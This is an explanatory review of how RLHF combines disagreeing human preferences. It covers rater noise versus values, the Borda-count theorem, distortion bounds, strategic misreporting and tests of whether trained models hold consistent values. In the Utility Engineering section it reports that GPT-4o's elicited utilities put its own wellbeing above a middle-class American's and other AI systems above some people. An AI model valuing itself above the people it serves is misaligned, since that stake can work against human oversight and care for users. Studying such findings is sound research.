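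In OpenAI's summarization paper, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This rise is consistent with either error or a difference in values. If everyone, researchers included, made mistakes one time in six, one would expect agreement to rise to about 78%. The rise would be the same if, on every pair, a minority of one person in six firmly held a different preference. The result shows that there was usually a majority preference, but not whether the minority was mistaken.

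The researchers also agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with one another. This suggests that many of their differences were oversights or misunderstandings, although some researchers may have given way to a colleague.

Other disagreements look less like mistakes. In one example from the paper, seven workers compared two summaries of an anxious post about shopping for a wedding dress. Summary A included more of the writer's worries but described one inaccurately, while summary B was accurate but missed the main point. Four workers chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this case because it was so close, and it seems quite possible that all seven workers read both summaries carefully.

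### Reading the same data as noise or as taste

Many training methods treat the minority's choices as random variation around one fixed preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) makes the stronger assumption that random noise has reversed a known share of the labels, and it adjusts the training loss so that these reversals have no effect on average.

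This approach works well if the assumption is right. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed some of the labels in several preference datasets, and the reward models performed no worse until 30–40% were reversed. But those reversals were random, so their effects on the scores largely cancel. If a fifth of raters dislike long answers, their labels all shift the scores in the same direction, so the experiment can't show that a reward model may safely ignore them.

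Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, reached a very different conclusion using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people compared the same responses. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair.

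| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and little from raters' errors. They inferred these causes from the responses without asking the raters, which weakens their evidence. A rater comparing two answers of very different lengths could still have clicked carelessly. The table also contains far more about length and layout than about morality. Even if all these preferences are real, losing a minority's taste in headings matters much less than losing its view on euthanasia.

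*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests that whether disagreement is noise or signal depends on the task. Disagreement is noise when there is a correct label that people miss because of inattention or unclear instructions. It is signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. Most tasks fall somewhere in between.

Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when a single question covered both helpfulness and safety. With separate questions, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Some of the original disagreement was therefore probably about how much weight to give each, which is a difference in values that can't be identified from answers to the single question.

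### Asking the same person again

The most direct test for random error is to ask the same person the same question again. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 workers chose response A. Each worker may have found the choice close and had a 73% chance of choosing A, or 73 may have firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B. Two different workers would agree about 61% of the time in either case, but a worker who answered twice would give the same answer about 61% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. Disagreement between people is evidence of lasting differences only to the extent that people agree with themselves more often than with each other.

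People can be inconsistent even about plain facts. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people sorted camera images into classes by how much cloud hid the view. One annotator relabeled 232 images after three months and chose exactly the same label 46% of the time, about as often as pairs of different people agreed on another set of images (47%). Most changes were to a neighboring class, so the annotator was generally unsure where to draw the line between classes.

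Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated questions in data about AI, including PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. When the same PRISM participant rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of cases. One participant saw the model answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting three times and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100.

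Most people probably don't have a strong opinion about a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues call such ratings non-attitudes, a term from polling research for answers that people give without having a view. Other people have relevant views but form a judgment on the spot. One participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.

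In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. About 71% of the time, a person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other, but nearly 17% of the time they differed by more than 30. One person rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, then rated a reworded version at 0.

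When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests, because inconsistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average. The researchers take this as evidence that the noise is biased in one direction. That may be right, but someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 will also look very consistent, because their scores have little room to vary. The study found no easy way to screen out inconsistent raters in advance, as age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

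These ratings contain a good deal of random error, probably more than people who see all disagreement as diversity would expect. But most repeated ratings were fairly close, so they weren't purely random. Repeating a question also can't show whether a consistent rating reflects a mistake or a value. A worker who never checks links will prefer the answer with a broken link every time, and someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will keep disagreeing with someone who takes it to mean "comforting". Researchers could tell raters the missing fact, or explain the question better, and see whether they change their minds. A rater who just likes short answers presumably wouldn't, because that preference doesn't depend on a missing fact or a misread question.

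### Checking whether background predicts the answer

If people's country, religion or profession predicts which response they choose, their choices can't be purely random. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a similar distinction between disagreement that varies systematically, across individuals or groups, and disagreement that varies at random. A model can learn only the systematic part.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes PRISM as covering 1,500 participants from 75 countries and showing that preferences about AI are subjective and depend on context. But PRISM is less suited to this test than it seems, because only one participant rated each conversation, as Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?*. If people from two countries give different ratings, they might have different values, or they might have had different conversations.

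In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing people the same responses. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. For most requests, two answers expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default. In every country, the average participant was near the balanced position, but many individuals leaned clearly one way or the other.

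People within each country differ so much that nationality is a poor guide to a person's values. But the spread doesn't show how lasting those differences are. If the requests were evenly divided, each participant saw only about seven on each of the two main value dimensions, so someone answering at random could easily have ended up some way from the middle. It would help to check whether people's choices on half of the requests predict their choices on the other half.

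The same researchers also found that ordinary preference data can miss differences in values. In their example, two users tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". One might want a reply that draws on their faith, and the other a secular one. If both responses on offer are secular, the users' choices won't show this difference. When models generated sets of four responses to everyday requests in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average contained a response expressing traditional values. Asking a model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Raters may therefore agree often only because the responses are too similar for differences in values to affect their choices.

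The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and 44% of the judgments come with a written explanation. The repeated judgments should allow a much more direct test for firm disagreement, and the explanations may help show which differences come from misunderstandings.

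Jha compared groups that differ in expertise. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. When both groups agreed internally, they still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This may reflect a real difference between experts and other people, but groups of two can also disagree by chance. If all four people shared the same preferences and each independently made a mistake one time in six, the groups would choose opposite winners in about 7% of such cases (ignoring ties).

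Another of Jha's results is harder to explain by error around a common standard. One would expect people to disagree most when the responses come from two models of similar quality, and much less when one model is clearly better. The majorities of the two groups differed about as often in either case, on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% from the least. The experts also disagreed with each other about half the time, so better qualifications did not produce a common view. (Quality here refers to a model's average performance, however, and a good model can still give a poor answer.)

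### Learning a range of scores

Repeating questions and recording raters' backgrounds costs money, and most existing datasets lack the necessary information. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) try to detect disagreement from raters' choices alone. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what the instructions were or what day of the week it was.

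Under distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of just one. In the simplest version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the standard bell curve. If A's mean is one point higher and the square root is 1, people choose A 84% of the time. If the square root is 3, they choose A only 63% of the time, although the means are the same. A narrower gap between the means would also give 63%, so a single pair can't reveal the spread. The model has to infer it from how similar responses do against stronger and weaker rivals.

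Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's data, where some workers had chosen the more helpful response and others had judged which response was harmful. The reward model had no information about which question each worker had answered. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. A lower r² means hidden context matters more.

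| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², version with fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions showed that something was missing from the combined data. The two versions give quite different values for the same data, so the drop is more informative than the individual values.

The range of scores also helped reduce the preference for harmful responses. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The researchers then used the version with fixed score levels and judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range. This reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A response that is very helpful by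 one standard and terrible by another has a wide range, so judging it by the bottom of that range gives it a low score.

But distributional preference learning doesn't separate error from differences in values. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both random mistakes and differences between people as hidden context. A response could get a wide range of scores because people want different things from it, or because it is about tax law and hardly anyone can judge it.

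Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether such methods can at least find the pairs that divide people. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a pair on which raters agreed; guessing would score 50%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 44% and 49%, even when trained on every rater's choice instead of the majority's. These models scored the two responses about as far apart in divided pairs as in agreed ones, so in practice a reward model may hide a split before RLHF can exaggerate it. An AI judge did no better, naming a winner for 74% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 73% of the agreed ones.

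The bell-curve method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but it was worse than ordinary reward models at predicting which response people preferred. The best of the newer versions reached 65% on HelpSteer2 and predicted preferences as well as ordinary reward models, or nearly as well. That is better than guessing, but a developer who needs to know whether a particular question divides people still has to ask several people.

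## Which average a reward model computes and whom it serves

A developer who does ask several people still has to combine their answers. Few developers choose a voting rule, but standard training applies one anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the points-based voting rule from the 23-voter example.

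### The Borda theorem

The Borda count of a response a is the average chance that a rater prefers it to a response picked at random from the same set of n responses:

B(a) = (1/n) · Σ P(a preferred to c)

The sum runs over every response c, and a's comparison with itself counts as one half. The theorem is that the reward model scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

The proof is short. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted wins match its actual wins, so at the best fit

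Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c)

The left side depends on response a only through its score r(a), and it increases with r(a), so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any response any score. It determines the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. In real preference data, most pairs never appear, and the reward model has to estimate their scores from similar text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) therefore treats the theorem as a limiting case, obscured in practice by sparse data and the need to generalize. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores did follow the Borda count closely, even where it differed from average utility. The theorem is probably best read as describing what standard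 training approximates, not as predicting the result for any particular prompt.

### A majority favorite that loses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The table counts how many people prefer each row's color to each column's.

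| | Over red | Over green | Over blue | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Blue is the first choice of three people in five and beats each of the other colors, so it is the Condorcet winner. Red still gets the highest total, because everybody prefers it to green. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put red about 0.31 above blue, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. With a reference model that gives each color equal probability and β = 0.1, the tuned model would answer "red" about 95% of the time. If the raters had compared only red and blue, the same training would have produced a model that answers "blue" 98% of the time.

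So pooling can override a majority as well as a minority. Whether that is wrong here depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which the rankings leave out. Nobody puts red last, while two people put blue last. If everyone's second choice is worth exactly halfway between their first and their third, the Borda totals are also the sums of people's utilities, and red is the best answer on average. But blue's supporters would click the same way if they thought red was almost as bad as green. If red were worth only 0.2 to each of them, on a scale where their favorite is worth 2, red's sum would drop to 4.6 and blue's would stay at 6.

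Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace Borda count with maximal lotteries, a rule that chooses the mix of responses that no other mix beats, on average, in head-to-head votes. They show that Nash learning approximates this rule. In this example the rule gives blue every time, so the two people who like red best would never see red. In a symmetrical cycle like the one about the novel, it gives each response a third of the time. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, though, it gives that response all of the probability, so it would not help anyone worried about preference collapse.

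### Mild preferences and strong needs

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, mostly from high-income families, whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while students who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college.

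Suppose, for example, that 80% of the students are high-income and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth 10 to each of the others. Including it would raise average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the clicks would favor leaving it out, so a chatbot tuned at β = 0.1 would almost never include it.

Expected utility, the average of what a response is worth to each person, would give the opposite result. A developer could estimate it by asking students for numerical ratings and fitting the reward model to those by least squares, which makes each score the average rating. (This works only if one student's 10 means the same as another's, a problem that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.)

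Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that a reward model can depart from expected utility even when every majority prefers the option with higher expected utility. So the Pell Grant result, where most students voted against the information, may not be due to majority rule alone.

| Share of raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
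| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The majorities are almost the same as in Xing's 60-60-88 example, and they rank A first. The reward model again ranks B first, although A's average utility is more than twice B's. B gets as much credit for a one-point lead over C as A gets for an eight-point lead.

More generally, Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses. A response that someone finds far better than the next one therefore counts no more than one they find barely better. This hurts the low-income students, but it can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and a rule that added up how strongly people say they prefer each response would reward them for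 being extreme.

The two averages agree when people's utilities scatter around each response's average independently and in the same way for every response. This reasonably describes random error, so someone who thinks raters' differences are mostly mistakes has good reason to trust the reward model's ranking. The condition doesn't hold for the Pell Grant, which divides students far more sharply than ordinary advice does.

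Collecting more comparisons can't fix the problem. Suppose half of raters gain 3 from response B compared with A, and the other half lose 1. B is then better by 1 on average. If half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, B is worse by 1 on average. Raters who always choose what they prefer split evenly in both cases, so the data are identical and no method can tell which case produced them. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend this result to raters who choose with some randomness. Anonymous comparisons still don't show which response has the higher average utility, but they found that just knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person allows a partial correction.

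A similar loss can occur even when people don't disagree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025), the "voters" are different requests, and the options are strategies a model might use to answer them. A model that can't tell in advance which requests are hard has to use one strategy for many of them. Double-checking every step makes most answers slightly worse, because they are longer, and a few answers much better. Comparisons count the many small losses but don't measure the size of the few large gains. The paper proves that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far short of the best one available, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

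### How much average utility RLHF can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put limits on the damage. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and define a method's distortion as

highest achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means that people may get only a third of the average utility they could have had. Where RLHF has to stay within some KL divergence of the reference model, "achievable" means achievable within the same limit. The choice of average utility as the goal is itself a moral assumption. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which has the same goal, justifies it by Harsanyi's theorem.

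People in this model choose with some randomness, each following a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(s · (u(x) − u(y)))

The number s measures how reliably people pick the response they like better. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) At s = 4.6, a person picks a response worth 0 to them over one worth 1 about 1% of the time.

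The randomness is useful because people with mild preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones, so the clicks contain some information about strength. But they contain less of it as preferences get stronger. At s = 4.6, a person who prefers a response by 0.1 picks it 61% of the time, 11 points above chance. Someone with a preference ten times as strong picks it 99% of the time, 49 points above chance, which is only about four times as far.

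Gölz and colleagues use this to show that every method loses some utility. Suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At s = 4.6, every pair of responses splits the clicks almost exactly in half. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others about 0.08, but the clicks don't show which response is the special one. With many responses to choose from, a method will almost certainly pick one of the others and get less than half of the achievable utility.

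Their main bounds are as follows.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about s/2 | at least about s/2 |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| RLHF | from about s to a multiple of s² | can grow exponentially with s |

At s = 4.6, the exact formula guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34 for Nash learning. For RLHF without a KL limit, the guarantee is 5.5.

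The exponential result needs a specific mismatch. Take three responses, again with s = 4.6.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96.5% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.965 |
| Share of comparisons won against c | 4.3% | 4.4% | – |

Almost everyone would like c, and c appears in nearly every comparison. But the reference model hardly ever writes c, and the KL limit stops RLHF from making it common, so the choice is between a and b. People comparing those two directly would pick a about 71% of the time, but the data contains almost no such comparisons. The reward model has learned about both mainly from their losses to c, and b loses slightly less often because a few people like it very much. RLHF therefore moves the output to b, which gives a sixth of the utility that a would have given. At s = 10, the same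 construction gives about 1/600 of a's utility. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not chosen independently.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model's output, not from RLHF itself. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within a fixed range. In what they call a representative regime, its distortion is roughly proportional to s · B, where B bounds how far, on a log scale, a response's frequency in the comparison data differs from its frequency in the reference model's output. When the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times s, which is optimal up to the constant. They conclude that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner".

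The two results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues had left open the case in which the comparisons come from the reference model, and their bad example depends on c being common in either the comparisons or the reference model's responses and almost absent from the other. Oko and colleagues settle that case, with clipping added. Which result matters more for a given model depends on where its developer got the comparisons. Raters usually compare responses from a recent version of the model in training, which should keep the mismatch fairly small. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses has less reason to expect a small mismatch.

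Because of the logarithm, even a large mismatch between the data and the model's output raises the new bound only modestly. A response that is a thousand times as common in the data as in the model's output contributes 6.9 to B, and one a million times as common contributes only 13.8. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. By this measure, the mismatch may often be extreme for long texts. If one model gives each word of a 1,000-word answer 10% more probability than another does, the logarithm of the ratio is already about 95, although the two models might express the same opinions equally often. The bound is of little use in such a case, but the actual loss isn't necessarily large.

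"Decent" also refers only to average utility. A policy with a perfect distortion of 1 can ignore a small group completely if doing so maximizes that average. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this, and call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for a diverse population.

### The effect of which responses raters compare

A response's average utility depends only on the response and the people who judge it. Its Borda count also depends on the responses it is compared with, so the way a developer samples responses can change which one ranks highest, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues show this with two groups of equal size.

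| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Training ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the sampled responses and A first when C makes up 4%, with A and B sharing the rest equally. A beats C more often than B does (57% of the time against 52%), so every additional comparison with C helps A. Such a small change can reverse the ranking because A and B nearly tie when raters compare them directly. A response with a large lead would be much harder to move out of first place.

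The same researchers looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favored each answer. When all the answers were sampled equally often, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed the Borda winner. The utilities are estimates from an assumed formula, and the respondents weren't rating a chatbot, but the example shows that ordinary political disagreement can make the two averages favor different answers.

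Showing raters more than two responses at a time can lead a reward model to favor what the minority prefers. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) simulate a population in which 60% of people prefer concise explanations, 40% prefer verbose ones, and everyone is indifferent between explanations of the same style. If a rater sees three concise explanations and one verbose one, each concise explanation wins 20% of the time and the verbose one wins 40%, because the concise explanations split their supporters. A standard reward model trained on these choices therefore scores the verbose explanation higher. In the simulation, a model trained on pairs was always concise, as the majority wanted, while one trained on larger sets was always verbose.

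### The incentive to misreport

Because a response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with, raters can help their favorite by lying about how they rank the others. In the color example, the three people who like blue best could claim to prefer green to red. If two of them do, red's total falls from 7 to 5, green's rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. If all three do, green has 5 points, and the two supporters of red, who prefer green to blue, can respond by ranking green above red. That gives green 7 points and the win, so the model would give an answer that was nobody's first choice and the last choice of three people in five.

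Raters need a motive to do this and some idea of how the developer will use their clicks. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says they become strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule". A crowdworker paid per comparison probably lacks that knowledge and has little interest in the result. A political campaign whose supporters rate a chatbot's answers, or a company whose model is on a public leaderboard, might have both the knowledge and the motive.

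Leaderboards provide the best data on how much manipulation could achieve. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulates it on more than 100,000 real votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models with Bradley–Terry scores. Insincere votes, at most a tenth of the total, moved some of the 55 models up by as many as 20 places. Many of those votes were on pairs that did not include the model that benefited. Adding copies of other models moved one model from 19th to 4th, though most gains from copies were between one and seven places. The study shows that the ranking is vulnerable but does not show that anyone has exploited it in this way. The figures may not carry over to RLHF, because a reward model has to generalize across prompts.

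Preventing such manipulation entirely can make the trained model serve raters much worse on average. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. They show that two existing methods designed for diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of one of them for everybody. But they prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average utility. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce terrible results for most voters.

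Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by making stronger assumptions. They assume that a response's value to each rater is a weighted sum of known features, such as caution and length, and that the model can adjust these features independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. If three raters' weights for caution are 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5. The third rater can't raise it by pretending that her weight is 100, but doing so would raise the mean from about 5 to 36. With enough data from each rater, raters gain almost nothing by lying, and with enough raters as well, the result approaches the highest average utility. However, the developer has to know which rater made each click, and a standard reward model discards that information.

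## Whether trained models hold one consistent set of values

Researchers can check a trained model's choices for contradictions, however the raters' judgments were combined. If training had merged incompatible opinions, the model's preferences might often form cycles, in which it usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found almost no such cycles in the largest models they tested. Other researchers have since asked different questions and found a good deal of inconsistency.

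### Fitting one scale to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models (18 open and 5 proprietary) and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question, normally ten times, and swapped the order of the options so that a bias toward answering "A" would cancel out.

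The simplest measure of consistency was how decisively a model chose. A model scored high if it picked the same outcome nearly every time, regardless of which letter labeled it. Larger models scored higher on this measure.

A model can have decisive preferences that still contradict each other, so the researchers also drew random sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Three pairwise preferences can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model with random preferences would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

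They also fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities and predicts choices with the same formula as the bell-curve version of distributional preference learning. They fitted it to some of a trained model's choices and measured how accurately it predicted the rest. Frequent cycles would lower the accuracy, since no utilities fit a cycle. Accuracy rose steadily as the trained models got larger.

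Lotteries were a harder test, because a model can rank outcomes perfectly and still misjudge the value of a gamble between them. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and receiving $100 has a utility of 10, an even chance of either should have a utility of 5. Larger models came closer to this expected value. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

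This is good evidence against a crude patchwork of values. But most random sets of three options are easy to rank consistently, since almost any sensible ranking puts $500,000 above $10 and both above an asteroid strike. Contradictions are more likely between options of nearly equal value. Large electorates also rarely produce cyclical preferences, so a model that faithfully averaged the public's preferences might pass the same tests as one whose preferences matched nobody's.

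### Consistent values and representative values

A model's values are consistent if its choices all fit one scale. They are representative if its choices match those of some population, including that population's disagreements. A lifelong partisan may have consistent values that don't represent the country. If a chatbot gave each answer as often as the public does, it would be representative, but it would contradict itself from one conversation to the next.

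Some of the values that Mazeika and colleagues found are hard to recognise as anyone's average. To compare how a model values different groups, they varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for that group. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of people at which they have equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The same method, applied to years of healthy life, put GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The researchers didn't ask people these questions, but presumably few would give the same answers.

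However, these exchange rates can exaggerate small differences in how a model values two groups. If two groups have the same a, the rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂) / a), so a rate of ten requires a utility gap of only 2.3 times a. If a model's choices barely depend on how many people are saved, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country over another produces a very large exchange rate. The ten-to-one figure may reflect low sensitivity to the number of people saved as much as a low value on American lives.

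Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar values, across different model families. They compared models' lists of utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause but didn't test this. Similar tuning could also contribute. Either way, a user who finds one model's values unrepresentative may not gain much by switching to a competitor.

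The same pattern appeared in politics. The researchers measured models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals, had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and other political entities, and placed the models and simulated entities on one map of their main differences. Most models were close together, which the researchers describe as consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. Because the politicians were simulated, the map is better evidence of how close the models are to each other than of how close they are to any real politician.

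Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to a newer model, GPT-5.1, and compared it with a panel of 23 human experts, who rated 48 principles for AI in education. For each principle, he wrote one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that violated it. He then had GPT-5.1 choose between every pair of the 144 scenarios ten times. He found no cycle in 99.78% of the sets of three scenarios he sampled, and a fitted utility function predicted 92.79% of the choices.

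The first figure is less remarkable than it looks, because a model that only distinguished good scenarios from neutral and bad ones, and had patternless preferences within each group, would still avoid cycles about 97% of the time. GPT-5.1 largely agreed with the experts where they agreed among themselves, and diverged where they were divided. When 17 of the experts considered emotional support, one wanted AI to give it directly, eight wanted AI to notice stress and refer the student to a person, and eight saw a place for both. GPT-5.1 consistently favored emotional responsiveness. A firm position on a question like that can be coherent and still misrepresent much of the panel.

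### Retraining a model on a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to give a model more representative values. Their ideal was a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a contested issue. They simulated one by having Llama 3.3 70B play six citizens for each question, with profiles from US census data and a randomly assigned party, Democratic or Republican. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 questions, training it to give each answer with a probability equal to its share of the simulated citizens' votes.

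On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly shrank. So ordinary supervised fine-tuning can change these utilities a good deal. It is much less clear whether they became more representative. No member of the public took part, and the simulated citizens voted without discussion. Six votes are also very few. If 60% of a population prefers one outcome, a random panel of six will favor the other 18% of the time and tie 28% of the time. The accuracy figure measures only agreement with the majority, so it doesn't show whether the model learned the minority's share, which the training data contained.

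### Changing the question

If a model has stable values, its answers shouldn't depend on trivial details of the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions from English into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabeling the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

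The order of the options did matter when a model had no clear preference. GPT-4o then tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. When choosing between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. Treating such answers as an even split also made the fitted utilities predict other choices better. The interpretation seems reasonable, but it means that a forced choice hides how often the model is indifferent.

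In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries, using either a four-point scale that required a preference or a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, as in the original study, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so this isn't an exact replication, but it shows that a headline finding can depend on which answers are available. The forced ranking may still be meaningful, because a person who says that all lives count equally may also lean one way when made to choose.

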